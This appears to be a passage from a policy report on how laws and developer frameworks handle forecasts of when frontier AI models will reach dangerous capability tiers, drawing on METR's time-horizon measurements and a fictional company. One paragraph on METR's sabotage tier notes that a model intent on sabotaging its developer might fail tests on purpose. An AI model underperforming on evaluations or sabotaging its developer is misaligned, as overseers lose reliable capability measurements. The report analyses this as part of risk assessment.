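New York's office is still getting started. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that Hochul had announced the hire and raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office must produce its first annual report in 2028 and can use it to recommend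 changes to the act.

### The federal FRONTIER Act bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's U.S. House bill, would put the Commerce Department in charge of overseeing frontier developers. The bill's July 22, 2026 text lists what a framework must contain, but the list does not include the date a developer expects to reach a higher risk tier.

The item on the list closest to a forecast is how a developer uses a third party to assess "the risk that such risk thresholds will be exceeded". Nothing in the California or New York law comes as close. An outside assessor might conclude, for instance, that a company's next model has a 30% chance of crossing a threshold. But the bill doesn't specify what period the assessment must cover, and a developer could satisfy the wording by having the assessor look only at finished models. The department would have to write minimum requirements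 for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. These must cover the topics on the list "at a minimum", so the department could add a timing estimate.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organization, which would report to the government at least every six months. If the organization decided that new capabilities had made its earlier conclusions invalid, it would have to file another report within seven days. The government would then hear about some dangerous models much sooner than a state that relies on quarterly summaries, but only after someone had noticed the capability. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A company's own estimate that it was about to reach a dangerous tier might be useful evidence of such a risk.

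The bill is weaker than the state laws in one respect. It bans false statements only when the developer knows they are inaccurate and makes them in the report it publishes with a new model, so a dishonest timing estimate in a framework would not violate the ban.

### EU and US texts compared

The US texts don't require developers to send anyone a timing estimate, so for those texts the table shows who receives the summaries of risk from internal use.

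| Text | Expected date required? | Recipient | Public or confidential | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for each risk with tiers | AI Office | Full framework goes to the AI Office; public summary only if needed to assess or reduce risk | Fines under the AI Act, but not for a missing estimate alone |
| California, SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services | Framework public; summaries confidential | $1 million per violation |
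| New York, RAISE Act | No | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Framework public; summaries confidential | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | None listed by METR or LegiScan | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Framework public from 2028; some information exempt from disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
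| Federal FRONTIER Act bill, July 2026 text | Not among the framework requirements | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Framework public; access to summaries restricted | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

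## How a developer can produce a timing estimate

The Code does not specify a method for estimating when a developer will reach a higher tier. A developer can start by choosing a measure, such as a test score, and deciding what score marks the tier. It then tests its best models and projects when scores will reach that threshold. Finally, it adjusts the date for its own training plans and states how uncertain the estimate is. An unclear threshold can make the estimate less reliable than a poor projection would.

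METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers to adapt, shows what a full estimate includes. The August 2025 version has an entry for cyber attack with blanks for the probability of exceeding the current tier within a stated number of months, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date, and the justification, underlying assumptions and uncertainty factors. METR gives no example values, and coming up with them is the hard part. A 10th percentile of four months means that the developer sees a 10% chance of having a model that exceeds the current tier within four months. A regulator would probably care most about the 10th percentile, because it gives an early date that is still likely enough to prepare for.

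### Finding a stand-in for the tier

OpenAI's definition of Critical describes attacks on well-protected systems, which a developer can't plot on a graph. To project a date, the developer needs an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for the tier. Under the cyber attack indicator in METR's template, a model reaches the tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two people who test the same model this way should mostly agree on whether it has reached the tier.

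They might still disagree about whether it is dangerous. METR warns in the template that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not map clearly to real-world harm. A model could solve every eight-hour challenge and still fail against a company whose staff notice the intrusion and shut it out. A weaker model could do great damage by attacking ten thousand companies and getting into twelve.

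An indicator also needs room to rise. The fictional company Larkfield counted how many practice networks its models took over, a score with a maximum of 40. Such scores often rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A straight line fitted to the slow early results then gives a date that is too late, as happened at Larkfield.

### METR's task time horizon

METR has developed an indicator with no built-in maximum, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. People often mistake this for how long a model can work by itself, but models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

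*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One task, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out a certain type of file from four file names. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model then attempted each task about eight times.

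Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve of this form:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and zero into 50%. When a task is as long as the model's horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so the model has a 50% chance of success.

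OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a revision with more long tasks, and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the long run. A developer that fits its trend to all the data since 2019 will therefore get a much later date than one that uses only the last two years. For a tier that may be a year away, the recent years are probably the better guide, since companies now train models quite differently than they did in 2019. But the estimate is noisier because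 there are fewer models to fit.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of the tasks. That month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because a model that passes nearly every test is at least that capable, but the tests can't measure how much more capable it is. In May, METR added a warning to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

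On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

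METR's doubling time has held up better under scrutiny than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times are systematically off by as much as individual people differ from each other, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human result for 29% of the tasks in the revised set and had to use an expert's estimate instead.

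Nguyen and Fithian also found that multiplying the horizon by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, which makes it easier to project from 40 hours upward. But their data end with a model from May 2026 and include very few tasks of 40 hours or more.

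### From a trend to a date

Suppose Larkfield drops its practice networks and uses time horizons instead. It decides that a tier 3 model is one that can carry out, half the time, attacks that would take an expert 160 hours, or about a month of work. Its best model has a horizon of 40 hours. If the trend continues, the time until it reaches tier 3 is:

t = D × log2(H\*/H0)

H0 is the present horizon, H\* is the horizon that marks the tier, and D is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. Going from 40 to 160 hours takes two doublings, so Larkfield would reach tier 3 in 8.6 months with a doubling time of 4.3 months, or in 14 months with the older figure of 7 months.

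Larkfield can't be sure that 160 hours is the right threshold, because the attacks it fears might need as few as 80 hours of expert work or as many as 640. The table gives the months until crossing for each combination.

| Horizon that marks the tier | D = 3.6 months | D = 4.3 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (1 doubling) | 3.6 | 4.3 | 7 |
| 160 hours (2 doublings) | 7.2 | 8.6 | 14 |
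| 640 hours (4 doublings) | 14.4 | 17.2 | 28 |

The wait roughly doubles if the doubling time changes from the fastest to the slowest figure, but it quadruples if the mark changes from 80 to 640 hours. Larkfield would therefore learn more from working out what a tier 3 attack involves than from refining its estimate of the trend.

The word "expert" alone can produce a range nearly as wide as the eightfold range for the mark. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing real problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A tier that requires "a month of expert work" could thus shift by two to four doublings, or 10 to 18 months at 4.3 months per doubling, depending on whether the expert already knows the target. A developer can avoid most of this problem by specifying the kind of expert in its definition.

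To fill in METR's template, Larkfield has to turn the table into percentiles. One simple way is to weight each row and column. If Larkfield gives the middle row 50% and the other two 25% each, does the same for the columns, and treats rows and columns as independent, its 10th percentile is 4.3 months, its 50th is 8.6 and its 90th is 17.2. The weights are a matter of judgment, so they belong in the justification, where the AI Office can question them.

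A developer with more data can do this by computer. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents change the economics of software, projects when models will handle tasks that take a person a week, month or year of work. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons, extends the line to the target length, and repeats this 10,000 times, each with a different random selection of the same models. The middle 90% of the resulting dates forms the range. The paper acknowledges that this range covers variation between models but not errors in METR's tasks. The method also takes the target as given, so a developer that copied it for a risk tier would get a range that looks rigorous but leaves out the largest uncertainty in the table.

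Developers should also copy the same paper's check, fitting the trend only to older models and seeing how well it matches the newer ones. A rough version is possible with METR's eight-hour cyber tier. When METR wrote the tier in August 2025, the newly released GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, a little under two doublings short of eight hours. Models would close that gap in about 13 months if the horizon doubled every seven months, or in about 8 months if it doubled every 4.3 months. Only six months after GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. This doesn't prove that the model had reached the cyber tier, because METR's measure mixes hacking with other software work.

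### Half the time, on a test

The choice of a 50% success rate also affects the date. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are a sixth to a quarter as long as those they complete half the time. If Larkfield defined tier 3 by 80% success, its 40-hour model would have a horizon of only about 7 to 10 hours. The company would then have to add at least two doublings, or 8.6 months, to its estimate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also adds two doublings but puts the delay at 14 months because it uses the older doubling time of seven months.

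The success rate that matters for an attack depends on the consequences of failure. A criminal who can try again undetected loses little from a failed attempt, so even a model that succeeds one time in ten may be dangerous. A spy agency attacking one well-guarded target may get only one chance, so it may need a more reliable model. A 50% horizon also averages over tasks on which a model's reliability can differ widely. According to METR, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who learned which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model for those.

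A larger problem is that test tasks differ from real work. METR built most of its original tasks so that a computer could score them, while much real work has no clear right answer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At 80% success, the benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or nearly 22 months at the 4.3-month rate. Naam derived the benchmark figures indirectly, from an index that combines many tests, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But a test by the research group Epoch AI is also consistent with benchmarks overstating performance on real work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six models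 real tasks from its own staff's work and that none met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead that index.

The gap is probably smaller for cyber attacks than for office work or research. Hacking resembles the tests more than most jobs do, because an attacker either gets into a system or doesn't, and the model can usually tell which. It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on tidy ones. Naam reports that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Naam's data come from real work, but they cover only four months, which is a short time to infer a trend from.

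### Unreleased models and training plans

Larkfield could have done everything so far with public data. Its own knowledge should improve the estimate at several points, beginning with H0. The Code counts unreleased models, so Larkfield has to start from the best model it has, while METR's page covers only public models and omits some of them. The May 2026 version, for example, had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

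Larkfield can easily mismeasure its own model. METR first tries different tools and instructions on a small set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. It also checks whether the model cheated and whether it had enough computing budget to finish. The process takes at least one to two weeks. A developer in a hurry that skips the trial of tools and instructions will probably underrate its model, and so expect to reach the next tier later than it will. If its value for H0 is half the true one, its estimate will be one doubling time too long.

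The dates on METR's graph are release dates, but the Code calls for an estimate of when a developer will have the model. If Larkfield usually has a model for three months before releasing it, a projected 8.6 months from one release to the release of a tier 3 model means that it will have the tier 3 model 5.6 months after the first release. Without this correction, a developer's estimates will all be too late by the same amount.

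A smooth trend also doesn't reflect that a company has new models only when it finishes training them. Suppose Larkfield has just finished its present model and will finish the next two in 6 and 12 months. If horizons double every 4.3 months, the first of these would have a horizon of about 105 hours and the second about 277. The trend reaches 160 hours at 8.6 months, but Larkfield will have no new model then, so its central estimate should be 12 months. There is also a real chance of 6 months if the next model turns out better than the trend. An outsider couldn't make this correction because only Larkfield knows its schedule.

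Training plans can also change the trend. METR's doubling time comes from years in which companies kept using more computing power and better methods. Larkfield's models may fall behind the trend if its next data center is six months late, or get ahead of it if AI systems are doing more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential evidence to examine whether such a speedup is happening. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup. If the pace doubled again, a doubling time of 4.3 months would fall to about 2.2 months, and Larkfield's wait of 8.6 months would be cut in half.

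Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how far to adjust their own projections. Anthropic can still use that evidence in its timing estimates.

All these adjustments require judgment. For example, in January 2026 the long-run trend implied that the longest horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, raised the central estimate to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, Cotra considered even this higher forecast much too low.

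A developer can also adjust the estimate in whichever direction suits it. It would be sensible to report the date from the trend alone next to the adjusted date, with a reason for the difference. A regulator could then see whether adjustments for "known training plans" always seem to make the estimated dates for dangerous tiers later.

### Asking experts what a score means

The worked example assumed that Larkfield could choose at least a rough horizon to mark its tier. Developers can make that choice less arbitrary through structured elicitation, a procedure for getting probabilities from experts without letting the most senior or talkative person decide the result.

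*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) applies this to one step in a cyber attack by estimating the probability that a criminal group successfully develops and deploys malware. Experts saw a task from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and imagined an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They then estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. The researchers repeated the question with harder tasks to link benchmark performance to a probability of harm.

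The study followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). In this kind of procedure, experts look into the question and give a first answer alone, compare their reasoning, then answer again privately. If they still disagree, the researchers combine their answers mathematically. The discussion helps clear up misunderstandings, such as two experts picturing very different criminal groups, and the second private answer makes it easier to disagree with the other experts.

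With a mapping like this, Larkfield could define tier 3 by risk and then find the matching score. Suppose its experts put a criminal group's chance of success at 10% without AI, 15% with a model that can solve 40-hour tasks and 30% with one that can solve 160-hour tasks. If Larkfield defines tier 3 as a 30% chance, then H\* is 160 hours. If the experts disagree about which task length corresponds to 30%, their answers give a range for H\*, and Larkfield no longer has to make up the weights in the table.

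The method has limits that adding more experts wouldn't remove. The hardest task a model can solve is a poor guide to how reliably it solves easier ones. The experts are also making judgments about criminals who use a hypothetical model, so they have no direct experience to draw on. Malware is also only one step in an attack, and a full estimate would need the number of groups that try, the chance that the victim's defenses fail, and the damage if they do. Still, a developer has to make these judgments to connect a test score to harm, and the procedure records them so that others can dispute them.

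Larkfield could use the same procedure to ask its staff directly for a date. Staff may know about a promising result that is not yet in any benchmark. But they all see the same company from the inside, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

### Why other risks are harder to project

Cyber attack is the easiest of the four required risks to project because developers can build practice targets, score the results automatically, and have human experts attempt the same tasks for comparison. Developers can also rerun the tests on each new model, so they soon have enough data points to estimate a trend. The other three risks lack some or all of these advantages.

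In METR's template, a model reaches the tier for chemical and biological weapons if its guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Because nobody can test this directly, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it matches Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on related benchmarks. The developers of those models had treated them as possibly dangerous out of caution, without establishing that they were. The benchmark threshold is therefore the level at which companies became worried, which may be well below the level at which models become dangerous.

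A better test would give novices a harmless but similar laboratory task and measure how much a model helps them. Such a study needs a laboratory, volunteers and a lot of time, and the developer may have a newer model before it ends. Few developers will repeat it often enough to get a trend. The next tier up is even harder to forecast, because METR suggests one only in a note, for models that help experts match a leading state's weapons program, and gives no way to measure it. Developers whose models have already reached the lower tier would have to forecast this one.

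METR left the tier definition for harmful manipulation blank, so there is no H\*, and it is hard to see what unit could replace hours of expert work. A researcher can measure how far one conversation shifts someone's opinion, but the Code addresses effects on large populations and powerful decision-makers. Those effects depend on how many people a model reaches, what else they hear and whether they learn to distrust it. A developer could therefore find that its models become more persuasive each year without being able to estimate when they will be able to swing an election.

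Developers can project some parts of loss of control fairly well and others hardly at all. In METR's template, a model reaches the tier for AI research when it can complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. Time horizons are well suited to projecting this. But research also requires judgment about what is worth doing. In tests of that judgment in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If every model so far has scored zero, developers can't estimate when one will succeed by extending a trend.

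A model can also reach the research tier by making machine-learning researchers more than twice as fast. METR's range for the speedup in overall progress at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times. The speed of individual researchers is a different measure, but if its range were similar, a developer could not tell whether it had already reached the tier, let alone when it would.

METR's template also has a tier for models that could sabotage their developer, for instance by weakening its security or corrupting the training of later models. METR thinks this would take high reliability on long projects. METR can't measure very high reliability well, because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks. A model that wanted to sabotage its developer might also fail tests on purpose, which would make its measured horizon too short. Whether a model would attempt sabotage depends on its propensities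 as well as its skill. A change in training could alter these propensities within weeks, in either direction, so past models are a poor guide to the next one.

A developer can still give percentiles for these risks, but it will have to base them mostly on judgment. It should then explain in its justification what evidence would change its estimate. For biological weapons, it might write that it would halve its median estimate if novices with the model's help completed a laboratory task twice as often as novices without it. The AI Office could check that statement as soon as the study was finished, without waiting for a dangerous model to arrive.

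## What developers have written about timing

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have all signed the part of the Code that requires timing estimates, but none of them is known to have published one. Their public frameworks mostly describe how they will notice that a model has reached a new tier and what they will do then.

Some developers promise to forecast internally when they will reach higher risk tiers, but don't commit to publishing the forecasts. Others rely on a safety buffer, which makes them act early without naming a date. For example, a developer can test at fixed intervals and set an alarm threshold well below the dangerous level. Some don't address timing at all.

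### How a safety buffer works

Suppose the fictional company Larkfield tests its models every six months and wants an alarm to go off before any model can do 160-hour attacks, its threshold for tier 3. If time horizons double every 4.3 months, they grow about 2.6-fold between tests, so Larkfield must set the alarm at 61 hours or less. If they double every 2.2 months, they grow 6.6-fold, and Larkfield must set it at 24 hours or less. Its present model, at 40 hours, would already have set off that alarm.

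A buffer therefore depends on a forecast of how fast models improve, even if nobody writes it down. It has an advantage over a date because Larkfield can act on a measurement without predicting when its data center will open. But a regulator learns nothing from a buffer until the alarm goes off, and then learns only that the tier may be less than one round of testing away.

### OpenAI's early promise to forecast

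OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on December 18, 2023, made forecasting one of the company's main safety tasks. OpenAI would predict how risks were likely to develop "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures", an argument that also supports the EU rule.

OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team to study how dangerous capabilities grow as models get larger, help build an internal "preparedness roadmap", and warn the company when a risk was about to rise. The team would report every month to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal committee), the company's leadership and the board.

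OpenAI committed to act if it had reached a tier or was "forecasted to reach" it. If it expected to reach High, it would strengthen its security by the time it got there. If it expected to reach Critical, it would have safeguards ready by then or stop developing the model except to make it safer.

OpenAI illustrated the process with a hypothetical cyberattack case. In it, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting models, updates its projections, and concludes that a model still in training will reach Critical within six months. The team asks for a fast-track decision, and the company stops training the model until it has adequate safeguards. In August 2026, when OpenAI had a model that might be Critical for cyber risk, its public account described test results from the previous few days, not a projection made six months earlier.

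The 2023 framework specified who at OpenAI would forecast, how often, who would read the forecasts and what the company would then have to do. The Code specifies less about all of these except who reads the forecasts. The framework didn't commit OpenAI to publish its forecasts or send them to a government. OpenAI's planned scorecard of its models' current risk levels would not have included expected dates.

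### What OpenAI removed in 2025

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, has no section on forecasting. OpenAI also removed the monthly reports and the team's duty to forecast.

Three commitments in OpenAI's framework still depend on forecasts. Models "forecasted to reach Critical capability" need extra safeguards during development. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will choose a point during development at which to apply the framework. It will also start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. The framework no longer assigns anyone to make these forecasts or sets a schedule for them.

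OpenAI's change log lists twelve key changes. OpenAI recorded that it had given safety drills a lower priority and dropped the names of the two lowest tiers, but it did not mention forecasting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study that scores these documents, warns that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening when developers give no change log or reasons. This is a real problem, but a change log alone doesn't solve it. Readers of OpenAI's log would have had to compare the two versions to notice that the forecasting section was gone.

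OpenAI may have had a good reason for the cut. In the same document, it explains that advances in reasoning let models gain new capabilities with less training than before. That would make forecasts based on the scale of training, the main method OpenAI described in 2023, less reliable. OpenAI does not say whether it made the cut for this reason. Since the company still needed time to build safeguards, less reliable forecasts would also be a reason to find another method or give wider ranges.

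OpenAI also changed the definition of the tier it would have been forecasting. In 2023, a model was Critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In 2025, it only had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier. Both versions also counted a model that could carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets by itself. Someone with a 2023 forecast for Critical could not simply check it against the date OpenAI rated Astra Critical. To score a timing estimate fairly, a regulator has to keep the old definition of the tier along with the old date.

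Version 2 does include one undated prediction that outsiders can check. OpenAI wrote of the Critical tier that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". On August 18, 2026, the company was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing framework, before finishing the update it had expected to come first.

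### OpenAI's 2026 documents

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework would be the most natural place for a timing estimate, because the company wrote it partly to meet the Code. It serves as OpenAI's full framework under California law and as the public summary of its EU framework. When OpenAI (2026) published it on May 28, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

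OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyber attack, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but gives no date by which it expects to reach any of them. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, though in 2023 it had four levels for persuasion. It now calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. The Code requires tiers for manipulation, and without them OpenAI has nothing to estimate a date for, though its approach may be a sensible way to reduce the risk.

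The forward-looking parts of OpenAI's framework are mostly safety buffers. OpenAI counts a tier as crossed when it can't rule that out, and it treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. Every six months, it decides whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models.

OpenAI also records "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. These conditions could be very useful to a regulator. For instance, a developer might write that its safeguards are adequate until a model can break into a certain kind of network without help. The developer would only have to add when it expects this to happen to give a timing estimate.

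OpenAI's statements since the August announcement have concentrated on the model being trained or released. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, the company proposed requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It hoped the documentation would eventually amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The main headings of its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, follow a model from research to internal use and then release, and none of them is about forecasting.

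A good safety case would bring back some forecasting, because a developer arguing that it can safely continue a training run has to estimate what the model will be able to do by the next check. That forecast might cover days or weeks, which helps the engineers running the training but gives a hospital little time to prepare.

OpenAI's decisions also affect its timing estimates directly. In August, Axios reported that the company was keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. An estimate that assumed the run would go ahead on schedule would then have been out of date.

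### Anthropic's test intervals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, relied on a safety buffer. The company would test for the next tier every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It aimed to set its warning thresholds at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that fell just short of a threshold in one test would have at most four times as much effective compute by the next test, which would still be below the dangerous level.

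Anthropic added a promise to forecast in version 2, published in October 2024. As part of a full assessment, its staff would informally predict whether more training, or better ways of drawing out a model's abilities, would change the results before the next full round of tests. This question is narrower than the Code's because it looks ahead only to the next round. According to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the company also took advice from expert forecasters, but used it to decide which risks to prioritize.

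### Anthropic's roadmap and risk reports

Anthropic reorganized its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, has the same main parts as version 3.0, from February: recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and governance. An appendix now covers the AI Safety Levels, the numbered sets of safeguards at the center of the earlier policies. None of the headings mentions capability forecasts.

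*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, gives a qualified defense of the rewrite. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but it also thinks the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. The same argument could apply to forecasting. A company that can't predict to within five years when it will reach a tier should say so, although it could do that by giving a wide range.

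The roadmap sets goals for Anthropic's safety work, not for its models' capabilities. On April 2, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of these goals by launching its planned "moonshot R&D" projects and completing an internal report on how better data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

A company could handle timing estimates the way Anthropic handles the goals in its roadmap. Anthropic reports whether it has met each goal, sets new ones when it does, and keeps a public archive of the old ones. The Code does not require anything similar for timing estimates.

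A regulator would benefit most from having both kinds of date. Suppose Larkfield expects to reach tier 3 in December 2027 and to finish its tier 3 safeguards in March 2028. The regulator would need both dates to see that Larkfield will have to slow down work on its model or speed up its safeguards.

Anthropic's Risk Reports could also include expected dates, and an outside reviewer could then check the reasoning behind them. Since version 3.2, in April, an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request external reviews of these reports, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

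Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would use a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The compliance framework has tiers for cyber attack, CBRN weapons, and sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic did not mention forecasts or harmful manipulation in the announcement.

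In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies. Such a law might prevent changes like OpenAI's removal of its forecasting section in 2025. A company that made a similar cut to its Californian framework today might have to justify it publicly.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind relies on a safety buffer. Its early-warning tests are meant to show when a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of testing, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute. Version 2.0 of the company's framework also had alert thresholds. When a model reached one, the company would draw up a response plan for its internal safety bodies to approve, according to the same comparison.

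These warnings would help Google DeepMind more than a government. The Institute reports that the company aims to inform the relevant authorities after a model has reached a Critical Capability Level. Under that policy, officials might not hear about a warning that the company's staff had known about for months.

xAI comes closest to a public forecast. Its August 2025 Risk Management Framework includes a plan to survey employees about important future developments in AI, according to the Institute, which lists the survey among the information xAI intends to publish, possibly with redactions. Surveys can count toward a timing estimate under the Code, but one on AI in general would be of little use unless xAI also asked when its own models would reach a stated tier.

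xAI also puts more weight on benchmark scores than most developers do. That makes a date easier to project, because xAI doesn't first have to decide which score marks the tier. The estimate might not matter much, however. xAI has written that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies, so passing a threshold may not lead it to hold the model back.

Microsoft uses descriptions instead of scores to define its risk tiers, arguing that they "offer important flexibility" while the science is young. That flexibility makes it harder to estimate when a model will reach a tier. It also makes the estimate easier to defend afterwards, because experts can disagree about whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, and Microsoft could dispute whether it had passed the tier at the date it gave. The problem is widespread, since every company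 scored less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate in the December 2025 study of developers' frameworks.

Amazon applies safeguards when tests "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a Critical Capability Threshold. A company that waits for this proof has less time to prepare than one that acts when it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Amazon and Microsoft both commit to testing at set times, but scheduled tests give early warning only if the company also sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level.

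Mistral AI was not among the twelve companies whose policies METR found in December 2025. If none of its models counts as having systemic risk, it doesn't have to give the AI Office a framework or a timing estimate.

### The frameworks compared

Because no dated estimates are known, there are no stated risks, ranges or reasons to compare. The table shows the nearest equivalents.

| Framework | Version | Dated estimate | Nearest equivalent | Type |
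|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 15, 2025; rewrite under way in August 2026 | None | Extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach Critical" | Implied promise to forecast |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | None in the public version | Tier counts as crossed if OpenAI is "unable to rule out" a crossing | Safety buffer |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | None known | "Frontier Safety Roadmap" with goals for safety work | Goals for safeguards, not dates for tiers |
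| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Announced December 2025 | None known | "Tiered system" for judging capabilities | Silence in the announcement |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 2026 | None known | Early-warning tests, as described for version 3.0 | Safety buffer |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 20, 2025 | None known | Planned survey of employees on future AI developments | Promise to gather forecasts |
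| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | In force December 2025 | None known | Tests at set times | Weak safety buffer |
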